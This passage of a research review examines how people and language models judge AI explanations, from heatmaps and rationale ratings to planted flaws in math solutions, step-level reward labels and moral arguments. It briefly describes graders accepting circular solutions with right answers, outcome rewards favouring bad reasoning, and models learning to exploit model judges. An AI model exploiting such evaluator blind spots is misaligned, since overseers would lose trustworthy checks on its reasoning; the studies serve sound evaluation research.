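| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

With GradCAM on birds, workers rejected 32.8% of wrong predictions and 27.6% of correct ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The heatmaps may also have contained little useful evidence. When a classifier mistakes one sparrow for another, the heatmap may still highlight the head and wings, as it would for a correct prediction.

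In another task, workers saw four heatmaps for the same photo, each for a different category, and chose the one for the correct category. With GradCAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. They were better at identifying the category the classifier had predicted, and did so 53.6% of the time even when the prediction was wrong. This suggests that workers often recognised the predicted category and assumed it was correct, which gives the right answer only when the classifier is right.

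Workers still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Looking for faulty classifiers

An inspector deciding whether to approve a classifier usually doesn't know what fault it might have. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each classifier was either normal or had one of several faults. The testers saw photos, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives median ratings for three ways of making the heatmap.

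| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. They were less sure about the one that relied on the background. Most noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the photo they expected, but some recommended it anyway, so the heatmaps did not reliably lead people to reject it.

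The researchers then ran a larger study of people who did not know what to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants again judged dog-breed classifiers, and the researchers told only some of them that a classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions.

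None of the explanations helped participants who had not received the warning. Among those who had, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible. This method measures how much a classifier's output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so it can only test for something the user already suspects.

The same paper describes computer tests that help explain the failure. In one, the researchers added a hospital's tag to X-rays of one age group, so that a classifier learned to use the tag. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal a difference from a normal classifier, so an inspector who saw only those images could miss the fault. On X-rays with the tag, heatmaps sometimes highlighted it even for a classifier that didn't use it, which could lead an inspector to reject a sound classifier.

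### When highlights help

The newsgroup experiment had nearly ideal conditions for non-expert judges. The faulty classifier relied on words that appeared in many messages, the highlights showed those words, and anyone could see that they had nothing to do with religion. Choosing messages that covered more of the words important to the classifier helped because a highlight can expose a bad word only in a message that contains it.

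Other faults have no such visible sign. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a classifier labels every sepia photo "retro", no set of image regions can explain why, because the tint is everywhere. A classifier can also use relevant words wrongly. Suppose it labels "not remotely funny" as positive and highlights "funny". Someone who checks only whether the highlighted words are relevant will approve. They would have to read the whole phrase to see that the classifier had ignored "not".

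Highlights also add little if people can already do the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanations, beyond what people already used. LIME heatmaps had moderate potential value for spotting deceptive text, which is hard for people. Most of the explanations had almost no potential value for judging whether a review was positive or negative.

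Most of these experiments used small text classifiers and image classifiers that are now old, so they are better evidence about how people read highlights than about current models. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of participants disliked highlighted words as explanations of why a system had flagged a review as fake. A few valued them for quick reading, and one wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

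In *HoT* (2025), language models highlighted the facts in a question and the places in their answers that used them, and people checked whether the answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. The highlights made people about 15 seconds faster, but also more inclined to believe an answer was right. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on real datasets.

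Such a result can depend on how often the model is right. Suppose highlights raise the share of correct answers that people accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 60%. If 90% of the model's answers are correct, people's overall accuracy rises from 78% to 85%. If only half are correct, it falls from 70% to 65%. In both cases, the share of the model's mistakes that people catch falls from 60% to 40%.

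## Rating the written rationale behind an answer

Readers often prefer written rationales to highlights. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* rated a language model's explanations above highlighted words on all six qualities measured, including satisfaction and understandability. The six ratings overlapped too much to show which quality had improved most, perhaps because people who like an explanation rate it highly on everything. To learn more than readers' general impression, researchers therefore need to ask questions that readers can tell apart.

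### Eight questions about one rationale

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 3,500 written rationales for answers to simple commonsense questions. Crowdworkers wrote some of the rationales, GPT-3.5 wrote others, and a further 500 were crowdworkers' rationales that GPT-3.5 had made more fluent. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each rationale on eight aspects.

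One question was whether a woman awakened because she took sleeping pills or because her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5's rationale was that the pills are "a direct cause of awakening", whereas snoring is only an indirect one. The table shows how workers rated this rationale and how well they agreed on each aspect across the dataset.

| Aspect | Question for the workers | Rating of the sleeping-pill rationale | Krippendorff's alpha, all rationales |
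|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer does it justify? | The pills | 0.87 |
| Contrastive | Does it clearly show the difference between the answers? | Yes | 0.78 |
| Related | Is it relevant to the question and answer? | Yes | 0.66 |
| Overall | How good is it, from 1 to 5 stars? | 1 | 0.61 |
| New information | How much does it add in support of the answer? | Some | 0.44 |
| Unnecessary information | Does it contain unnecessary statements? | No | 0.43 |
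| Factual | Are the stated facts generally true? | No | 0.40 |
| Well-written | Is it coherent, grammatical and fluent? | Yes | 0.37 |

Workers agreed most on which answer a rationale argued for and whether it compared the answers, both of which they could check by reading the text. They agreed much less on whether its facts were true. Alpha, the measure of agreement, may be low for truth partly because the labels were lopsided, with the majority calling only 4% of rationales untrue. But the labels for relatedness were also lopsided, with the majority calling 93% of rationales related, and alpha was still 0.66.

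None of the eight questions is about whether the reasoning is valid. "Supports" records which answer a rationale favors, not how well it supports that answer. In another item, the question is why someone refilled a water bottle. The rationale is that water kept in the fridge would not need refilling, which rules out the fridge as the cause but doesn't mention that the bottle was empty. Workers rated this rationale well written, related, factual and contrastive but gave it only two stars overall, and that overall rating was the clearest sign that something was missing.

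These workers were an unusually select group. About 700 people took a qualification test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and the researchers hand-picked 28. They also clarified the guidelines during the trials and paid about $20 an hour. A less carefully recruited crowd might agree less.

### What earns a high rating

Brassard and colleagues also tested how well the other aspects predicted the overall rating. New information had 58% of the predictive weight, factual accuracy 20%, and good writing 7%. Whether the rationale argued for the correct answer had only 2%. These shares are hard to interpret because bad rationales often fail in several ways at once. One that argues for a wrong answer may also contain a false statement.

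Greater fluency alone raised the workers' ratings only slightly. They judged 34% of the rationales from CoS-E, an older crowd-written dataset, to be well written, and gave the set an average of 1.89 stars. For a set of CoS-E rationales that GPT-3.5 had made more fluent, the figures were 72% and 2.06 stars.

### Model-written and human-written rationales

Crowds sometimes prefer a model's rationales to those of other crowdworkers. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) took 250 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA that a question-answering program had answered correctly. GPT-3.5 wrote a rationale for each answer, using facts from a database of common knowledge. For each question, three Mechanical Turk workers compared GPT-3.5's rationale with a crowd-written one from ECQA, a more detailed successor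 to CoS-E. Both kinds of rationale argued for the chosen answer and against the others.

Mishra and colleagues report that workers preferred the model's rationale 67.2% of the time and the human one 37.8%. These figures add up to 105%, so the exact margin is uncertain, but either figure implies a clear preference for the model's rationale.

The workers rated each rationale on seven aspects, which gives evidence about why they preferred the model's. They rated the model's rationales higher for new information, for sufficiently justifying the answer and for arguing convincingly against the other answers. They rated the two kinds about the same for factual accuracy, support for the answer and clarity, and found the model's more repetitive. No single aspect explains the preference. The strongest correlations with it, for factual accuracy and convincing counterarguments, were only 0.29.

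Agreement among workers was also low, with an alpha of 0.13 for the preference and between −0.04 and 0.15 for the separate aspects. Agreement may have been higher in *ACORN* partly because its rationales ranged from nonsense to careful arguments, while Mishra and colleagues' workers often had to choose between two reasonable texts. With so little agreement, three workers can't settle which of two rationales is better, although 750 judgements can still show a general preference.

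The quality of the human rationales matters too. *ACORN* includes ratings of ECQA's rationales, of new crowd-written rationales for a set of cause-and-effect questions, and of GPT-3.5's rationales for both sets of questions.

| Questions and writer | Average stars | Share called well written |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, crowdworkers (ECQA) | 3.05 | 57% |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 3.20 | 97% |
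| Cause and effect, crowdworkers | 4.32 | 97% |
| Cause and effect, GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 100% |

For the cause-and-effect questions, Brassard and colleagues hand-picked the writers, paid them about $20 an hour and told them to focus on the key difference between the answers. These writers' rationales did slightly better than GPT-3.5's. The preference that Mishra and colleagues found may therefore reflect the quality of ECQA's rationales as much as the quality of the language models' rationales.

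Crowd workers showed the opposite preference with an older model. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) trained T5, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, to write rationales for CommonsenseQA. Mechanical Turk workers compared these with ECQA's on 120 questions and said which gave background knowledge that helped to answer the question. They chose only ECQA's rationale for 43% of the questions, only T5's for 23%, both for 19% and neither for 15%.

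Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that workers judge a rationale partly by what appears next to it. For the same 120 questions, workers found background knowledge in 63% of ECQA rationales shown beside T5's, but in 86% of those shown beside the poorer ones from CoS-E. The figure for CoS-E rationales was 30% beside ECQA's and 46% beside T5's. Different workers may have done each comparison, but differences this large make it risky to treat such percentages as a fixed property of a dataset.

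Readers often favour model-written text. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 participants each compared five pairs of articles. They preferred the model's article for clarity in 62% of responses and the human-written one in 30%.

### Language models as raters

If crowd ratings are expensive and inconsistent, a language model might replace some of the raters. Brassard and colleagues tested this by replacing one randomly chosen worker's ratings with a model's and recalculating alpha. Averaged over the eight aspects, alpha was 0.570 with five people, 0.587 when GPT-4o replaced one of them, and 0.580 when either Llama 3.1 or Mixtral did. It fell to 0.547 with Gemma 2, a smaller model. An earlier version of the paper, *Acorn* (2024), reported that replacement more often lowered agreement, but most of the models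 it tested were older and weaker.

The larger models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with one another. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the workers' majority verdicts, and the correlation was lowest for unnecessary information. This agreement doesn't show that the models' ratings were right, or that a model can replace the whole panel.

The researchers also tried adding a model to a small panel. The verdicts of two workers and a model correlated at 0.83 with those of the original five workers, compared with 0.89 for three workers. This comparison favours the three-worker panel, because the third worker's ratings had helped determine the original verdicts.

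A later model did better on a different task. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated how well AI assistants' responses supported users' control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the average human score (alpha of 0.583) than individual workers did with the average of the other workers' scores (average alpha of 0.320).

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* that neither people nor models reliably detect false content in written explanations. They compared how 216 people and 14 models rated explanations for film recommendations. Some of the prompts used to generate the explanations left out both the user's viewing history and how the system had found the film. The researchers recommend checking the facts separately.

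### Ratings and usefulness

A rationale can also be useful to another model, as extra input or as training material. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested whether the rationales people rate highly are the ones that help another model. They trained one version of GPT-2 only to write rationales and another to classify answers as well. They then gave the rationales to a separate classifier that answered CommonsenseQA questions. The raters were three of the researchers, not crowdworkers.

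| Rationale | Rated valid | Rated factually correct | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2, trained only to explain | 28.5% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, trained to explain and classify | 10.7% | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| Human-written (ECQA) | 49.0% | 59.3% | 94.5% |

The raters found far more valid reasoning in the rationales from the version that only explained, but both versions helped the classifier about equally. For example, "painful memories" is a wrong option in a question about how an archaeologist felt on seeing fake artefacts. The explanation-only version wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is sensible but adds little. The other wrote an irrelevant remark about someone afraid of being embarrassed. Kunz and colleagues suggest that such remarks may help by hinting at other answers.

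Ratings weren't completely unrelated to usefulness, since the human-written rationales had both the highest ratings and the highest accuracy. But a rationale can also help a classifier by giving away the answer. Sun and colleagues found that 45% of CoS-E rationales did this without offering any background knowledge. One rationale, for a question about where to find a cheap book, is "discount shop retail shop". Rationales like this raised T5's accuracy from 47% to 89%, even when only 5% of the training questions came with rationales. Only 59 rationales gave background knowledge without revealing the answer. A reader would learn more from these, but they raised accuracy less, from 41% to 60%.

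The gap also appears with reasoning traces from newer models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of trace for questions about the timing of events. Three of the four answered best after training on traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The researchers also asked 100 Prolific participants to rate the traces, 25 for each kind. R1's traces scored lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5. The highest scores, up to 4.86, went to correct traces that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts, and these were among the least useful for training.

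High ratings and usefulness can also go together. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces for medical calculations. The methods that produced the best-rated traces also tended to lead other models to agree on an answer. That answer could be wrong, though, and the ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than accuracy. The pattern is tentative because the study compared only four methods.

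### What a high rating can show

A high average rating shows that lay readers find a rationale clear and think it supports the answer. It is weaker evidence that the rationale is sound, partly because the rating may depend on what readers already think of the answer. Mishra and colleagues told their crowdworkers to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, so the experiment could not show whether they would notice when a rationale supported a wrong answer.

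The same researchers ran a smaller study that included wrong answers. Twenty-two employees of a research laboratory answered 15 questions themselves before seeing the program's answer and GPT-3.5's rationale. They typically rated the rationale 6 or 7 out of 7 when they agreed with the answer, and 2 or 3 when they disagreed. Rating rationales this way is reasonable for commonsense questions, where people can usually recognise a wrong answer. It gives little reassurance about questions they can't answer, especially since *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales can change how plausible an answer seems.

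A high rating can't show that a model used the stated reason to reach its answer. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, one program chose the answer and GPT-3.5 explained it. GPT-3.5 had the question, the answer and some relevant facts, but no record of how the program chose.

Asking readers directly about the model's reasons doesn't solve the problem. Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated how well each trace helped them understand why the model "acted or concluded the way it did". The algorithm's traces scored highest of the four kinds, at 4.86 out of 5, although no language model had produced them.

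Researchers can instead test a stated reason by intervening in the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) altered models to remove the information in one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether the models' answers changed. The steps whose removal affected the answers most did not match well with those that people found plausible.

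## Finding faulty steps in worked solutions

In school mathematics, researchers can plant an error at a known step in a solution, then count how many errors people miss and how many sound solutions they reject. This is harder to do with commonsense rationales. People who see a correct final answer may not check the steps closely. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, addressed this by giving people solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

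### Four ways to break a solution

The researchers started with sound solutions and damaged either the solution or the problem, but kept the original answer. The table shows each kind of damage in a problem from the study's grading instructions. In that problem, half the students in a class of 24 are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are doing homework. The question is how many are doing homework. A sound solution calculates that 12 students are reading and 8 are playing board games, adds these to get 20, and subtracts 20 from 24 to get 4.

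| Flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The problem lacks a fact that the solution uses | The problem doesn't mention 24 students, but the solution starts from 24 |
| Shuffled reasoning | The steps are in the wrong order | The solution subtracts 20 from 24 before showing where the 20 comes from |
| Missing reasoning | An essential step is absent | The solution adds 12 and 8 without explaining the 8 |
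| Circular reasoning | The solution asserts the answer instead of deriving it | The number must be 4, because only 4 completes the class |

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote the circular solutions under instructions to sound confident and academic and to do no arithmetic. The researchers checked all 1,001 damaged items by hand.

### The toy trucks

One circular solution is for a problem about how many toy trucks Jeff has, given that he has twice as many toy cars as trucks and 60 vehicles altogether. If he has *t* trucks, he has 2*t* cars, so 3*t* = 60 and *t* = 20.

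The circular solution also gives 20, but it never divides 60 by 3. It cites a nonexistent "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20". The reasons given are that 20 is the only whole number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars, and that with any other number of trucks, this would not be the collection described.

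The text is flawed because its wording gives a reader no reason to arrive at 20 rather than 15. It would sound just as convincing with 15 in place of 20 throughout, although 15 trucks and 30 cars make only 45 vehicles.

However, a reader can check that the claim about 20 is true, since 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks on roughly these grounds. It credited the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which appears nowhere in the solution, and dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary terminology. Sun and colleagues call this forced rationalization. Graders often fill in what they think the writer meant, and this is an extreme form of that.

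### How well people graded

The participants were 195 US adults on Prolific with at least a secondary education. All had completed more than 50 earlier tasks with an approval rating above 99% and passed three check questions. They earned $10 for a session that took a median of 38 minutes, plus 10 cents for each item they got right. They were allowed to use a calculator but not AI.

Their problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the set, each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

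Each participant solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. A grade of 3 meant the solution had no flaws, and the researchers counted any lower grade as a rejection.

| Task | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% |
| Reject a wrong answer with bad reasoning | 80.3% |
| Reject a right answer with bad reasoning | 74.5% |

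Participants therefore detected bad reasoning behind right answers 74.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 16.9%. The 74.5% is significantly lower than each of the other three figures, although the tests do not account for each participant having supplied three results of each kind.

Participants marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, so some of those who gave a flawed solution a low grade probably missed the real flaw. If they saw imaginary faults in flawed solutions as often as in sound ones, they noticed the real flaw only about 69% of the time.

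The two sets of flawed solutions contained different errors, so the results don't show that right answers made people less careful. Solutions with wrong answers had ordinary mistakes, such as an arithmetic slip or a misread problem, while those with right answers had the four kinds of damage in the table. A cleaner test would give two groups the same flawed steps and change only the final answer.

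If only a tenth of right answers had bad reasoning, about two out of three flags from a judge with the participants' average rates would be mistaken.

### When a step is missing

Participants did worst when a step was missing, rejecting about half of those solutions. They rejected only 17% of the sound ones, so they were noticing some of the gaps rather than guessing at random, although Sun and colleagues describe their accuracy on missing steps as near chance.

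One solution with a missing step is for a problem about a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between stops. The solution correctly gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the answer without showing the subtraction of the last 15.

Some readers will do the subtraction in their heads without noticing that it isn't on the page. Others will notice but think the step is too obvious to need writing out. Only the first group has missed anything, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The grading instructions listed "logical leaps" as a serious fault, but none of the six graded examples that participants saw had a missing step, though one had shuffled steps and another a missing premise. The gold label for these items therefore depends partly on a convention about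 how much a writer may leave out, which the participants may not have shared.

Hiring more judges wouldn't solve this. If each of five judges independently rejects half of the solutions with a missing step, the majority will also reject half of them.

### Comparison with models

The researchers gave the same grading task to nine reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They were much less reliable at rejecting solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. OpenAI's o1 rejected 25.2% of those solutions, GPT 5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%.

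The participants' 74.5% is better than most of these results, but their problems were easier. More than half of the flawed solutions the models checked were for problems from MATH, which has harder competition problems, and the models did worse on those than on GSM8K. People might have done worse on them too. The newest models did much better than the older ones, so any human advantage may be temporary.

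Sun and colleagues found direct evidence that correct final answers caused four smaller models to accept flawed solutions. They increased the final answer in these solutions by 1 and left the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. In some of these rejections, the models objected only to the new wrong answer and not to the bad reasoning.

The models also wrote more text when judging a flawed solution that reached the right answer than when solving a problem, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

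### Six ways of laying out the reasoning

The format of a model's reasoning may affect how easily people find its errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats of reasoning written by GPT-5. The plainest were a direct answer and a simple chain of steps. In the other four, GPT-5 sampled several chains and took a majority vote, wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into smaller questions, or adapted a general template.

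The 50 participants were students who responded to course announcements at the authors' university. For the error-finding task, each student saw one problem in all six formats. Some traces were correct, and others contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles.

| Format | Picked the right step | False alarms | Students who found it most helpful |
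|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Plain chain | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
| Several chains with a vote | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| General template | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

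The first column of percentages counts only flawed traces in which the student identified a step as wrong. Students noticed an error in more than 90% of flawed traces in every format. The formats differed mainly in how often students could locate the error. Even when students picked the right step, they correctly named the type of error only 39% of the time.

These detection rates are well above the 74.5% for Sun and colleagues' participants, but the students' task was probably easier. A planted calculation error is visible on the page, unlike a missing step. Students also saw the same problem six times, so they could have spotted an error by noticing that a number differed between versions.

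Lim and colleagues conclude that the format people prefer is not the one that helps them most. Their counts are strong evidence only for a difference in how well people locate errors. If the plain chain and the plan were equally good for this, a gap as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The false-alarm counts, 2 of 26 against 5 of 26, differ by only three verdicts, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The plan was the most popular format by only two votes.

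The result for locating errors also comes from only six plain chains and six plans with planted errors, so one or two unusually hard-to-spot errors could account for much of the difference. The plain chain did have the highest average rating for ease of understanding, at 4.12 out of 5.

Students also disagreed when Lim and colleagues asked them which step led most directly to the answer, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37 across the six formats. The students were judging the text, and a step that looks important to a reader may not have influenced the model. Low agreement is still a problem for developers who want to collect people's judgments of which steps matter. Judgments of whether a step is correct may be more reliable, and developers have collected many of them for training.

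### Training a model to judge steps

To improve a model's reasoning, a developer can reward correct final answers, which is called outcome supervision. This is easy when a program can check the answers, but it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on final answers. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly calculated that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12.

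Process supervision uses verdicts on each step instead. Developers collect solutions with labelled steps and train a reward model to predict the labels. For each step *t* of a new solution, this model estimates a probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. One common way to score the whole solution is to multiply these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

A four-step solution with a probability of 0.97 for every step scores about 0.89. If one step's probability falls to 0.30 and the others stay at 0.97, the score falls to about 0.27. Developers can use the scores to choose the best of many solutions, or as rewards for training the model that writes them.

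### Labelling school word problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The researchers labelled every step before the marked step as correct, and the marked step and every later one as incorrect.

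To qualify, annotators had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and 21 of 91 candidates passed. Two annotators then independently labelled each problem in a fifth of the training set. The researchers discarded all work by four annotators who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, and who had usually been wrong when they disagreed. The final training data contained 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions.

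After this selection, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers calculated them on the same solutions they had used to remove unreliable annotators. They still show that carefully selected people can agree closely on where a school-level solution goes wrong.

Agreement was much lower for solutions with right answers, which Uesato and colleagues used to measure how often a model reaches a right answer by bad reasoning. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole trace was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa was low partly because most of the traces were sound, so the two would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The researchers suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while flaws behind a right answer can be subtle.

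Some of the disputed verdicts were about presentation. For example, one annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as the first error in a solution that the researchers considered correct.

These disagreements affect the study's main comparison, between a model trained only on final answers and one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. The table shows how often annotators found bad reasoning behind their right answers.

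| Model | Both annotators found an error | At least one did | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers | 7.9% | 31.7% | 19.8% |
| Trained on human-written solutions | 4.8% | 18.0% | 11.4% |

The model trained on final answers did worse by both standards, which supports the claim that outcome supervision leaves more bad reasoning in place. The amount of bad reasoning is much less certain, because the two standards give results that differ by a factor of about four for each model.

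### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) labelled far more steps, from solutions to harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. An OpenAI model wrote the solutions.

Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and appropriate and made progress, neutral if it was correct and appropriate but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers showed them the correct final answer but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one method.

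To enter the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. The researchers mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling. They removed labellers whose work deteriorated and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. These checks compared labellers with the researchers rather than with one another, so they don't produce a figure comparable to Uesato and colleagues' kappa.

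The researchers chose solutions that would improve the reward model the most. In the main phase, these were mostly solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, since the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer.

This choice also meant that, for most solutions, the labellers could see that the final answer was wrong, so they knew there was an error to find. Uesato and colleagues found high agreement on a similar task, but much lower agreement when the answer was right. Because most of its solutions have wrong answers, PRM800K contains relatively few examples of bad reasoning behind a right answer, which a program that checks answers can't catch.

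The labels were useful for choosing right answers. When the reward model trained on them picked the best of many attempts at each test problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics-contest questions, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. Both tests scored only the final answer, so they don't show how well the reward model detects bad reasoning when the answer is right.

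### Who labels the steps now

Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers now often use automatic ones. In a common method, Monte Carlo estimation, a language model continues the solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, so six out of eight gives a score of 0.75.

This method can give a faulty step a high score because the continuations still reach the right answer, a weakness that human labellers don't share. In the solution about the bike trip, any sensible continuation from "25 miles" does so despite the missing subtraction. A capable model may also correct an earlier error as it continues. Sun and colleagues suspect that such labels train reward models to accept solutions because their answers are right. They tested three process reward models and one other judging model on their set of flawed solutions.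 These models rejected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the solutions with right answers and bad reasoning, and between 18% and 49% of those with a missing step. The results are consistent with the suspicion but don't establish it, since the researchers didn't compare reward models trained on different kinds of labels.

Developers can also ask a language model to label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, used QwQ-32B for this. The researchers labelled 50 of the same traces themselves and agreed with its labels on 84% of the steps. A further audit with a more advanced model gave a kappa of 0.82 for steps that stated an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Labelling the reasoning steps required judging whether they added useful new information, which is partly a matter of opinion.

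Programs that check proofs, such as Lean, avoid this subjectivity where they apply, because they accept a proof only if every step follows by strict formal rules. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the trained judge with programmed checks, on the grounds that a model can learn to exploit any judge that is itself a model. Neither approach works for reasoning that nobody can express formally.

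People, often specialists, still supply the gold labels for testing automatic judges. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, had three experts decide whether a model's reasoning about computer code was correct. Before the experts discussed their disagreements, Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for 139 traces about summarizing code and 0.95 for 252 about finding bugs. Both are far above the 0.34 for right answers to school problems, even though code is the more specialized subject. Expertise may explain some of the difference, but the experts had also written detailed rules together before they started.

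## Noticing flaws in moral reasoning

Moral arguments are harder to grade than school mathematics because no calculation settles the verdict and people routinely leave premises unstated. Researchers can still plant flaws in an argument and test whether readers notice them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom read one explanation of a moral verdict.

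### How the researchers planted the flaws

GPT-4 wrote the explanations for 400 everyday scenarios from MORALISE, a benchmark that pairs an image with a short description and labels the behaviour morally acceptable or unacceptable. The label reflects the majority view of human judges, so Park and colleagues treated it as a reference point, not as moral truth. The explanations described the scene and reasoned step by step to a verdict, which matched the label in some cases and contradicted it in others.

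A language model identified sentences that the verdict depended on, and the researchers' procedure then created flawed versions by changing the explanation in one of three ways. Suppose an image shows a man picking up a phone from a café table, and the description says that its owner is at the counter and hasn't given him permission. The accompanying table shows what each flaw might look like in an explanation of why this is wrong.

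| Flaw | Change to the explanation | Café example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Deletes an important sentence and smooths over the gap | Never mentions that the owner hasn't given permission |
| Contradiction | Reverses a claim so that it conflicts with another step | Calls the phone someone else's, then calls it the man's own |
| Invented detail | Adds something plausible that is in neither the image nor the description | Mentions a waiter shouting at the man |

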